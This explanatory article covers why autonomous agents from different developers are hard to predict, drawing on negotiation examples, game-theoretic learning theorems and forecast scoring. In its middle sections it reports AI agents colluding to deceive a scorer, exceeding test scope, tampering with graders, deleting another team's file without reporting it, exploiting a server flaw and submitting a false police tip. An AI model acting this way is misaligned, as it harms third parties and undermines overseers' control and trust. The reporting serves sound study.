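# Predicting the behaviour of autonomous agents whose internals are unknown in open multi-agent systems

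## What are open multi-agent systems, and what is being predicted?

A multi-agent system is a setting in which two or more agents act and one agent's actions can change what another does or knows. The system is open if agents from different makers can join and leave it and nobody designs or owns the whole. Online marketplaces in which programs buy and sell for their owners are the obvious example, and ad hoc wireless networks, in which devices relay traffic for whatever other devices are nearby, are an older one. An agent in an open system often deals with agents it has not encountered before. Its success depends on what they do next, but it cannot inspect their internals, so it has to predict their behaviour from what it can observe. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace this problem back to game theorists of the early 1950s and also find it in dialogue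 systems, poker programs, robot soccer and automated negotiation.

Suppose a small manufacturer lets a software agent buy its cardboard. Every Monday, the buyer's agent bargains with a wholesaler's agent over the price of a pallet. The buyer's agent opens at 80 euros and the seller's at 120. In each round, both agents choose at the same time whether to concede, which moves their price 5 euros towards the other's, or hold. They have a deal once the prices meet or cross, and if the prices cross, they split the difference. After ten rounds without a deal, they stop bargaining until the next week. The seller's agent also makes promises, such as delivery by Thursday. Each side would prefer the other to concede, but if both hold in every round, neither gets anything. The buyer's agent does not know who built the seller's agent, how it works, the lowest price it will accept or what its owner told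 it to do.

### Agents and their internals

Researchers have never settled on one definition of an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, offer a weak notion that few people would dispute. Under it, an agent is a computer system that works without direct intervention, has some control over its actions and internal state, interacts with other agents, responds to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, use nearly the same criteria to exclude thermostats, which sense a room and act on it unsupervised but have no flexibility in how they meet their objective. For prediction, it is enough to define an agent as a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of some objective, whether it is a program, a robot or a language model with tools.

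Many of today's agents are of the last kind. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes them as working in a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A language model does the planning. The software around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. Other software supplies tools and memory.

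Autonomy is the degree to which an agent itself decides what to do. A harness can reduce it by making the agent wait for a human's approval before certain steps. Autonomy also covers whether to grant a request. Wooldridge and Jennings list "benevolence", the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and so always try to do what others ask, and "veracity", the assumption that they never knowingly pass on false information. The weak notion of an agent implies neither. If the wholesaler's agent were benevolent, it would be easy to predict, because the buyer could ask for a price of 90 and expect to get it. A seller's agent with its own owner to serve may refuse, or may agree to deliver on Thursday and then deliver on Monday.

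An agent's internals are whatever produces its behaviour: code, weights, instructions, memory, tools, goals and beliefs. Outsiders usually cannot inspect them, sometimes by design. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed running large computer systems as markets. They built their proposal on encapsulation, the rule that one piece of software cannot directly read or tamper with the contents of another, which they compared to property rights. Encapsulation lets a programmer reason about one component without worrying that another will change it. In a negotiation, it also hides the seller's lowest price from the buyer and the buyer's highest price from the seller.

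Goals and beliefs may well be the most useful items on this list for a predictor. Wooldridge and Jennings quote John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who held that talk of a machine's beliefs and wants is "most useful when applied to entities whose structure is incompletely known". One can describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes people want it to, but the description doesn't help, because everybody knows how a switch works. It does help with the seller's agent, because the predictor doesn't know how that agent works. Saying that the agent "wants" to clear its stock describes a pattern in its behaviour without implying anything about what goes on inside it.

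### Two senses of "open"

The word "open" has two meanings in this literature, and authors do not always say which they intend.

Under one definition, from Albrecht and Stone, a multi-agent system is open if agents may enter and leave at any time, without necessarily telling the others, and closed if the number of agents stays constant and all of them start together. They found that virtually all the work they surveyed assumed closed systems.

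The other sense of "open" is the older of the two and concerns who made the agents. Hewitt and de Jong (1982), in *Open Systems*, expected computer applications to become based on communication between sub-systems that different people had developed separately, because of competition, differing goals and responsibilities, economics and distance. They wrote that such a system has no global objects, and that its parts have nothing in common except the ability to communicate. They also expected the parts to keep evolving. *Extending Agents by Transmitting Protocols in Open Systems* (De Silva, Winikoff and Liu, 2003) uses "open" in this sense, for systems whose agents come from different organisations and may have different architectures. In its example, a bidding agent finds an auctioneer's agent online and has to ask it for the rules of the auction. Because the bidder doesn't know the auctioneer's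 agent, it checks the rules before using them, and rejects them if, for example, they would have it send a credit card number before it has bid on anything.

A system can be open in one sense but not the other. A robot soccer league among universities has many makers but a fixed list of players, while a company that starts and stops copies of its own coding agent all day has constant turnover but only one maker. The two kinds of openness also make prediction harder in different ways. Turnover shortens the record of any one agent's behaviour, and a variety of makers widens the range of behaviours that a predictor has to distinguish using that record. Van Eijk, de Boer and colleagues (1999), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, connect the two by observing that agents cannot have complete built-in information about newcomers, because nobody had that information when the agents were made. The cardboard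 buyer faces both problems, since it did not choose the seller's maker and a different agent may answer under the wholesaler's name next Monday.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share: one organisation runs everything, several organisations accept common rules, or there is no central authority and distrust is the default. After talking to a selection of firms in mid-2026, they concluded that companies rarely connected agents to one another by design and tightly restricted the agents that dealt with customers. But consumers' own agents had begun to appear as users of those companies' services. Fully open systems of language-model agents were therefore at an early stage, and were emerging partly without the companies having planned for them.

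### What a model of an agent predicts

Albrecht and Stone define an agent model as a function that takes some portion of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about the modelled agent. They write the history as H = ⟨o¹, o², …, oᵗ⟩, where each o is what the modelling agent observed at one time step. For the buyer, an observation consists of each side's current price and the move it has just made. P(a | H) is the probability that the modelled agent takes action a after history H. If the seller's agent concedes seven times in ten in the present situation, P(concede | H) = 0.7 and P(hold | H) = 0.3. These probabilities describe the seller's actual behaviour, and the buyer has only an estimate of them, which can be far from the true values.

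Instead of the next action, a model may predict the agent's goal or current plan (such as whether the seller is clearing old stock or testing how much the buyer will pay), when it will act, or a class of behaviour such as "aggressive" or "defensive". The choice depends on how the modelling agent will use the prediction. A planner can use action probabilities directly to work out the likely results of each move, whereas a class label is enough if the buyer has a ready-made strategy for each class. Predicting whether the seller will keep a promise also means predicting an action, but one further in the future, since the buyer must decide on Monday and won't find out until Thursday whether the seller kept it.

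Three more terms recur throughout the field. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history, which is P(a | H) for every H. A type is one hypothesis about the modelled agent's complete policy, and the modelling agent assigns it a probability. For example, the buyer might assign 0.6 to "copies my last move" and 0.4 to "holds until round eight". A best response is the action or policy that does best against a given prediction of the other agents' behaviour. If the buyer expects the seller to give way after every hold, the buyer's best response is to hold.

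### What a model assumes

Every method for building such a model makes assumptions about the agent being modelled. Albrecht and Stone list the main ones, and much of the disagreement about how predictable agents are comes from accepting different assumptions.

A model may assume that the agent's choices are deterministic, meaning that after any history one action has probability 1. This makes learning and planning much simpler, but it rules out an agent that randomises on purpose or makes mistakes. Taken literally, the assumption barely constrains the agent's observed behaviour, because a complete history never occurs twice. On the second Monday, for example, the history already includes the first. The assumption becomes useful for prediction only when the model also specifies which parts of the history matter.

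Those parts are the decision factors, and a model may treat them as known or unknown. The seller's agent might consider only the buyer's last move, how often the buyer has conceded over the past month, or the stock in the warehouse. A model's predictions can be badly unreliable if it leaves out the factor that matters, but a model that includes every factor may never have enough data. Each round of the cardboard negotiation has four possible outcomes (two moves for each side), so a model that conditions on the last five rounds needs up to 4⁵ = 1,024 separate estimates. At ten rounds a week, the buyer would need about two years to encounter each case once, even if no case repeated. Warehouse stock is even harder to account for because the buyer can't observe it.

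An agent's behaviour may also be fixed or changing. The simplest fixed agent reacts only to the latest observation, so that P(a | H) = P(a | oᵗ). A seller that copies the buyer's last move is fixed in this sense, even though its moves vary from round to round, but a seller that studies the buyer and adjusts is not. The distinction is not sharp, because a learning rule is itself a policy that maps longer histories to different probabilities, and a model that takes in the entire history can in principle represent it. Taking in the entire history does not help, however, if the wholesaler replaces the language model behind its agent, which changes the policy without leaving any mark in H. Early methods mostly did not address changing behaviour. Albrecht and Stone tabulate 29 entries for methods that reconstruct a policy from observed actions, of which only three allow for changing behaviour and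 five do not require the decision factors to be known in advance.

The remaining assumptions matter most when there are more than two agents or when observation is poor. With two sellers, a model may treat their choices as independent and multiply the separate probabilities of conceding to get the probability that both concede. That fails if the sellers coordinate. A model that infers intentions also needs an assumption about whether the agents' goals are shared or in conflict, because a concession from a partner is evidence of different intentions than one from a rival. The buyer and seller here have some of each, since both want a deal but they disagree about the price. Finally, the modelling agent may see everything that happens or only some of it.

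### Scoring a prediction

Suppose the buyer's agent forecasts a 70 per cent chance that the seller concedes, and the seller holds. Was the forecast wrong? One round cannot settle that, but a series of forecasts can be compared with a series of outcomes. A common measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. In the version usual for yes-or-no events, one writes 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts the outcome from the forecast, squares the difference, and averages over all forecasts. Lower is better. Here are four rounds:

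| Round | Forecast that the seller concedes | What the seller did | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | conceded (1) | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.7 | conceded (1) | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.6 | held (0) | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.3 | held (0) | 0.09 |

The errors add up to 0.58, and the Brier score is 0.58 / 4 = 0.145. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Perfect foresight scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome every time scores 1. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

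The score rewards honest forecasts. If the seller really concedes with probability q and the buyer forecasts p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Forecasting exactly q makes the first term zero. The second term depends only on the seller's behaviour, and no forecast can reduce it while q remains the best available description of that behaviour. Against a seller that concedes at random seven times in ten, the best achievable score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 the buyer would get by always forecasting 0.5. Against a deterministic seller, 0.21 would be a poor result. A bad score alone therefore does not show whether the buyer has a bad model or the seller is close to a coin toss.

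The Brier score also gives every round equal weight, regardless of what is at stake. If the seller's agent keeps ninety-nine promises about single pallets and breaks the hundredth, on the year's largest order, a buyer that forecast "kept" with certainty every time still gets a near-perfect score of 0.01.

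## Why are autonomous agents from different developers hard to predict?

The seller's agent could be hard to predict even if it never acted at random, because it can refuse the buyer's requests, its owner keeps its aims and design private, it changes over time, and its moves depend partly on the buyer's. The difficulty comes from the combination of these properties. Autonomy alone would not be enough, since a seller's agent that rejects every price below 90 euros makes its own decisions, but anyone who knows the rule can predict them perfectly. Agents built on language models add further variation.

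### An agent can refuse

Most software consists of parts that run whenever other parts call them. In object-oriented programming, a common style, an object combines data with procedures, called methods, that act on the data. When one object calls another's method, the method runs. Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, called objects "totally obedient to one another" because an object has no control over whether its methods run. Michael Wooldridge's slogan for how agents differ, which appears in Autonolas' *Agent-oriented development*, a guide for programmers, is "objects do it for free; agents do it because they want to". An agent controls whether it performs an action that another agent requests.

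Suppose the buyer's agent asks the seller's agent for delivery by Thursday. The seller's agent may agree, refuse, or offer Friday at a lower price. If the buyer's agent were instead calling a method in its own code, its programmer could read the method and see what would follow. The call might still fail because of a bug, but no part of the program would decide whether to comply. Jennings concluded that, in general, nobody can determine at the outset whether a request to another agent will take one message or a long negotiation, or how it will end. Autonolas adds that an answer may be false, cover only part of the request, or arrive too late to be useful. The seller's agent may also not answer, and the buyer can't tell whether the silence means a refusal or a lost message.

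Jennings thought this flexibility was worth the unpredictability it brings. One of his examples is a factory that makes goods to order. The standard practice was to draw up a central schedule for the whole day, which would have made everything predictable if plants had kept to it. They rarely did, because machines failed and operations overran. Several companies instead gave every part and every machine its own agent, and the parts' agents negotiated with the machines' agents for the work they needed. Nobody could say in the morning which machine would process which part, but Jennings reports that throughput rose and the plants coped better with failures. The overall result can therefore be dependable even when individual moves are unpredictable. But the factory's agents all worked for the same company, whereas the wholesaler's agent has no such reason to use its flexibility for the buyer's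 benefit.

### Aims and designs are private

The buyer could predict many refusals if it knew what the wholesaler wanted, but the wholesaler has good reason to hide this. If the buyer learned the lowest price the wholesaler would accept, it would offer exactly that price and wait.

Different aims can produce identical moves for a long time, so the buyer may be unable to work out the seller's aims from its moves. For example, the seller's agent might concede in each of the first four rounds, bringing its price down to 100 euros, and then hold for five rounds. Perhaps 100 is the lowest price it will accept, and it will never concede again. Or perhaps it could go down to 85 and is waiting for the buyer to give in, planning to concede in round ten if the buyer hasn't. The history is the same in both cases, but the correct probability of a concession in round ten is 0 in the first case and 1 in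 the second.

An agent cannot come with complete information about agents that join the system later, as van Eijk and colleagues observed. For example, if a buyer agent's hypotheses cover only the kinds of seller its developer thought of, a new kind of seller may fit none of them.

### Learning and interaction

Agents that learn can also make one another's predictions wrong. Suppose the buyer notices that the seller tends to concede after two holds in a row, and so begins every negotiation with two holds. If the seller's agent also learns, it may find that conceding leads to more holds, and stop conceding. The buyer's prediction would then fail because the buyer had acted on it. Game theorists have proved that, under some conditions, such learners cannot all end up predicting one another correctly.

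Even two simple agents that never learn can produce patterns together that neither shows alone. Suppose both follow the rule "copy the other's last move". If both concede in round one, they keep conceding and agree on 100 euros after four rounds. If one concedes and the other holds, they take turns conceding and reach the same price after eight rounds. If both hold, they hold forever and never trade. Only the opening moves differ between these cases. A single mistake can also change the pattern. If one agent holds when it is its turn to concede, both hold from then on.

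Researchers call patterns of this kind emergent. Jennings wrote that emergent behaviour makes it extremely difficult, and sometimes impossible, to predict a whole system from its components. This was a qualitative judgement based on more than a decade of building such systems, and his paper contains no theorems or experiments. Emergence alone does not make behaviour unpredictable, since anyone who knows both copying agents' rules and opening moves can calculate the result in a minute. In an open system, however, the buyer has only its own rule and opening move to work from.

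Large groups of agents can behave in much stranger ways. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident during a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. These agents all came from a single developer, which knew far more about them than an outsider would.

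According to Jennings, designers can reduce such surprises by using interaction protocols with properties they can prove in advance, fixed organisational structures, and limits on how agents interact. These methods all work by removing some of the flexibility that made agents attractive.

### What language models add

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model computes a score z for every possible next token, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The usual formula is

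pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. As a simplified case, let the seller's model choose directly between the words "concede" and "hold", with scores that give "concede" a probability of 0.7 when T = 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9 and the probability rises to about 0.84. As T approaches zero, the model concedes every time. The buyer sees neither the scores nor the temperature. Real agents usually write out some reasoning before they act, which gives chance more room, because one early word can lead to a different plan.

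Even dozens of test runs can leave wide uncertainty about how often an agent misbehaves. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test, in ways that affected real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent). If the runs were independent, they narrow the underlying rate only to between about 11 and 35 per cent. The cardboard buyer, which gets one promise a week, would need most of a year to learn as much about how often the seller breaks its word, and the seller's behaviour would have to stay the same throughout.

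Language models are also sensitive to small changes in wording, as Reid and colleagues point out. In a negotiation, the buyer's messages become part of the input to the seller's model, so "We can't go above 95" and "95 is our limit" may get different replies even though they mean the same thing to a person.

The buyer never sees most of what the seller's model reads, including its owner's instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much instructions can matter by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checking every run for cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Telling the models not to cheat, in increasingly severe terms, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but increased it in four models. The 1,518 runs amount to one per model, task and set of instructions, so each model's rate under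 each set of instructions comes from only 23 runs, and some of the four increases may be chance. If any of them is real, a buyer that read the seller's instructions could still get the direction of their effect wrong, unless it also knew how that model responds to them.

The seller's operator may not know everything that shapes its agent. In June 2026, Anthropic announced safeguards to enforce its ban on using Claude to develop competing models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the company's statement that users of its Fable 5 model would not see these safeguards at work. The methods included altering prompts, applying steering vectors (which shift a model's internal activity to push its output in a chosen direction) and retraining a small share of the model's parameters. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, so a cardboard wholesaler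 would probably never notice a change, but it also could not tell the buyer about one.

Finally, the same model can behave differently in different software. Reid and colleagues attribute part of the recent progress in agents to better harnesses, which improve a given model's performance. A wholesaler's agent with a record of past Mondays may learn that this buyer always gives in by round eight. Without the record, the same model would have to learn this again every week. So even if the wholesaler truthfully states which model it uses, much of its agent's policy remains unknown.

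### How much do developers' agents differ?

The best recent comparison comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent had the job of freeing up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. These are some of the results, as published by Gray Swan and Faisal:

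| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences in the table are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise.

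With a gap that large, a predictor benefits from knowing which model it faces. Suppose the seller's agent is equally likely to run on GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash, and cheats as often as it did in the tests. A buyer that doesn't know which model it faces should forecast cheating with probability 0.318, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.217. A buyer that knows the model can forecast 0.008 or 0.628 accordingly, which lowers the expected score to 0.121. This assumes that the rates carry over to bargaining over cardboard, which nobody has shown. Gray Swan's scenarios concern agents that cheat on work for their own users, and an agent that serves its owner faithfully might still mislead the other side.

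A model that rarely cheats may still be unreliable in other respects. Gray Swan also tests resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant. A buyer that ranked sellers on a single scale of trustworthiness would mispredict how some of them behave.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models acting in ways the company had not intended on other organisations' websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts several of the cases. One model could not reach a tool on a university's server that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in the server's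 software and used it to run commands there. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms. On 18 July it came to a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip from a supposed witness.

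Anthropic said that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but they show that secrecy cannot be the only reason agents are hard to predict. Anthropic built these models, could inspect their weights and wrote their instructions, yet it did not discover the false tip until 28 September. Even if the wholesaler gave the buyer its agent's weights and instructions, the buyer would be no better placed than Anthropic was in July.

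### Is a competent agent easier to predict?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's work suggests an objection to much of this. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to calculate from its physical make-up. The second is to assume that it will work as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. Like McCarthy's talk of a machine's beliefs and wants, this method suits things whose internals are unknown. It works better the more competent the agent is, because it cannot predict blunders. On this view, a seller's agent with a known goal should be easier to predict if it is skilled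 than if it is clumsy.

Knowing that an agent is competent is sometimes enough to predict what it will do. If a wholesaler will not sell below 90 euros and a buyer makes a final offer of 85, the wholesaler's agent will refuse if it is competent, whatever its code looks like, while an erratic agent might accept.

But knowing an agent's goal is often not enough to predict its action. Suppose that round ten begins with the buyer at 95 euros and the seller at 100, and that the seller's agent aims for the highest possible price above 90 this week. If it holds and the buyer concedes, it sells at 100, a gain of 10. If it concedes and the buyer holds, it sells at 95, a gain of 5. If both concede, the prices cross and they split the difference, for a gain of 7.5. If both hold, it gains nothing. Let p be the probability the seller's agent assigns to the buyer conceding. Holding is then worth 10p on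 average, and conceding is worth 7.5p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 2.5p. Holding is better if p is above two thirds, and conceding if it is below. Even though the buyer knows the agent's goal exactly and can trust its arithmetic, it cannot predict the agent's move without knowing what the agent believes about the buyer.

Knowing an agent's goal also helps more in predicting the outcome than in predicting how the agent will reach it. Anthropic attributed most of the actions in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. Someone who knew that the model was trying to get the university's tool, and knew how capable it was, might have predicted that it would keep trying, but it would have been much harder to predict that it would break into the server. A more capable agent is more likely to succeed, but it also has more ways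 to do so, and the people affected may care more about the method than the goal. The objection therefore holds for simple choices with known goals and beliefs, but weakens as an agent's options multiply.

### Do shared models make agents alike?

Another objection is that agents from different makers may differ mostly in superficial ways. If thousands of companies build their agents on a handful of base models, a buyer that has bargained with one seller has learned something about many others.

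There is good evidence that models resemble one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. Kouremetis also found some uniformity in conduct, as all but one of his 22 models cheated before he added any instruction against it.

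The models resemble each other less in the details. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* contrasts two models that broke the rules of cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. An observer who took a stated concern as a sign of restraint would have misjudged GPT-5.6 Sol. Models from the same developer can also differ. In Gray Swan's table, OpenAI's two models cheated at almost the same rate, but Google's rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as the later Opus 5.5. The name of the developer, or even of the model family, may therefore be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour without the exact version.

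A shared model gives the buyer a better first guess about an unfamiliar seller, if the buyer can find out which model the seller uses. But it also makes relying on several sellers at once riskier, because they may fail together. Suppose that two wholesalers' agents each break one delivery promise in ten. If they fail independently, both will fail on the same day one time in a hundred. If they run on the same model and the same circumstances cause both to fail, this can happen as often as one time in ten, in which case splitting an order between them would make the buyer no safer.

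## Can rational agents learn to predict each other at all?

Suppose the cardboard buyer's agent and the seller's agent were perfect reasoners with unlimited time to think, and nobody ever changed their designs. Some theorems in game theory show that each could learn to predict the other just by watching it bargain, and others show that it could not. These theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the game and about which policies each agent considers possible before the first move.

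### Learning from a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the main positive result. It considers two or more players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs (how much every outcome is worth to it) and chooses the best policy given its beliefs about the others. Before play begins, it assigns probabilities to the others' possible policies, and these form its prior. After each move, it updates them with Bayes' rule, multiplying each policy's probability by the probability that policy gave to the observed move, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The prior contains a grain of truth if it gives a probability above zero, however small, to the policies the others actually follow.

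If every prior contains a grain of truth, the players' forecasts become accurate in the long run and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. A forecast is accurate if its probabilities match the true ones, so the buyer can accurately forecast even a seller that chooses at random.

Suppose the seller's agent alternates, conceding in one round and holding in the next. The buyer initially assigns a probability of 0.01 to this pattern and 0.99 to the seller choosing each move by tossing a fair coin. Each move the seller makes has a probability of 1 under the alternation hypothesis and one half under the coin hypothesis, so every round doubles the odds in favour of alternation. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 1,024 to 99 after ten rounds.

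| Rounds observed | Buyer's probability that the seller alternates | Probability the buyer gives to the seller's actual next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 0.244 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.956 |
| 15 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Even a prior of one in a million would only delay this, since twenty doublings, or two Mondays of bargaining, make up for it. A prior of exactly zero can never rise, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A buyer that had ruled out alternation would forecast 0.5 forever and get a Brier score of 0.25 against a seller it could have predicted perfectly.

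Learning takes much longer when the hypotheses make similar predictions. Suppose the seller concedes at random seven times in ten, but the buyer initially considers a rate of six in ten a million times more likely. Each round shifts the log odds by an average of only 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. The buyer needs a total shift of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, to reach even odds, which takes around 640 rounds. In the meantime, its forecasts are off by only 0.1, so the slow learning does little harm.

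*Belief Learning*, a draft encyclopedia entry, gives two reasons why the theorem is weaker than it may look. First, the forecasts become accurate only for what actually happens. If the buyer always gives in by round eight, it may be wrong forever about what the seller would have done in round nine. Second, the players approach an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, and patient players typically have a vast number of those. So someone who knew that both cardboard agents met the theorem's conditions still could not work out what price they would settle on.

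### Which priors contain a grain of truth?

The designer of the buyer's agent doesn't know the seller's policy and so can't write it into the prior. The obvious remedy is to include as many policies as possible. Because the seller is learning too, these have to include policies that cover how the seller revises its beliefs about the buyer.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a toy case in which this works, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player considers only policies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, and defect from then on", including one in which t never comes. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these policies, its best response is also one of them. Two such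 players therefore have a grain of truth about each other, and they end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever. If the players also consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider, so broadening the prior has removed the grain of truth.

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised an earlier result of his from 1997 and proved that the difficulty is a common one. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs can meet all of these conditions:

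- Learnability: whenever each player follows a policy that the other considers possible, both learn to predict what happens.
- Consistency: each player has a best response to its own beliefs among the policies that the other considers possible.
- Diversity: players who consider a policy possible also consider simple variations on it possible, such as a policy that does the same calculation but holds wherever the original concedes.

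Suppose the buyer and seller each believe that the other concedes with some fixed but unknown probability. These beliefs are learnable and diverse but not consistent, because a rational agent does not concede at a fixed rate. In the round-ten example, the seller's agent is certain to hold if it thinks the buyer is likely enough to concede, and is otherwise certain to concede. Each agent has therefore ruled out what the other is doing. Nachbar compares this to each player being "certain that he were more sophisticated than his opponent". The same problem arises if each player believes that the other remembers only the last k rounds, because its own best response then needs a memory of more than k rounds.

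The proof relies on what Nachbar calls an evil twin. An evil twin of a buyer's policy is a seller's policy that the buyer, if it learned to predict it, would no longer want to meet with its own policy. Suppose all three conditions hold. By consistency, the seller considers possible at least one policy that is a best response to the buyer's beliefs. By diversity, the buyer considers an evil twin of that policy possible. By learnability, a buyer that followed the policy against the twin would learn to predict the twin, and would then find that the policy was a mistake. But a best response should not turn out to be a mistake against an opponent that the buyer had allowed for, so the three conditions cannot all hold.

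The theorem covers only some games. For players who care little about the future, it requires that neither has an action that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the other does. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition because defecting is always better. The round-ten situation meets it if the seller's limit is 90 euros and the buyer's is 105, since each agent should hold if the other concedes and concede if the other holds. To cover players regardless of how much they care about the future, Nachbar needs a stronger condition, which matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games satisfy.

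*Belief Learning* notes that players with inconsistent beliefs still learn to predict one another in many games, so Nachbar's theorem does not show that prediction must fail. The theorem concerns what an agent's maker can arrange in advance. For beliefs to be both learnable and consistent, each side's beliefs must already exclude some plausible variations, and these must be ones the other side will not use. A maker could build such matching assumptions into its own agents, but agents in an open system would have them only by luck or prior agreement.

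### When acting on a forecast spoils it

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games rational agents cannot learn to predict each other, whatever their priors or methods of learning. Their main example is matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. A version could arise in the cardboard trade. Suppose each delivery consists of a front and a back pallet, the seller's agent packs one of them short, and the buyer has time to weigh only one. The buyer gains 10 euros in compensation from the seller if it weighs the short pallet, and loses 10 euros to the seller if it weighs the other.

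If both know these payoffs, the only equilibrium is for each to choose at random with equal probabilities. Each can then forecast the other's probabilities perfectly, but a forecast of 0.5 does not help decide which pallet to weigh.

Foster and Young add a little private uncertainty. Perhaps the buyer finds the back pallet slightly harder to reach, and the seller finds the front one slightly easier to tamper with, but neither knows the other's exact costs. (In the original, the players win ice cream, milk shakes, cola and chips, and each player's tastes are private.) If both agents care only about the current delivery, the argument runs as follows:

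1. The buyer forecasts that the seller will probably short the front pallet. Since it is rational, it weighs the front pallet for certain.
2. If the seller forecasts well, it expects the buyer to weigh the front pallet, and so it shorts the back one for certain.
3. The buyer's forecast was therefore badly wrong. Any other forecast that leads to a definite choice fails in the same way, for one side or the other.
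4. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises. But a rational agent randomises only if its two options are worth exactly the same to it.
5. That almost never happens. Say the buyer values a catch at the front at 10.30 euros, a catch at the back at 10.10, and a miss at −10. It is then indifferent only if its forecast that the seller will short the front pallet equals 20.1/40.4, about 0.4975. After any given number of deliveries, only a finite number of histories are possible, so the buyer can hold only a finite number of different forecasts. If its payoffs come from a continuous range, the probability that one of those forecasts hits the required number exactly is zero.

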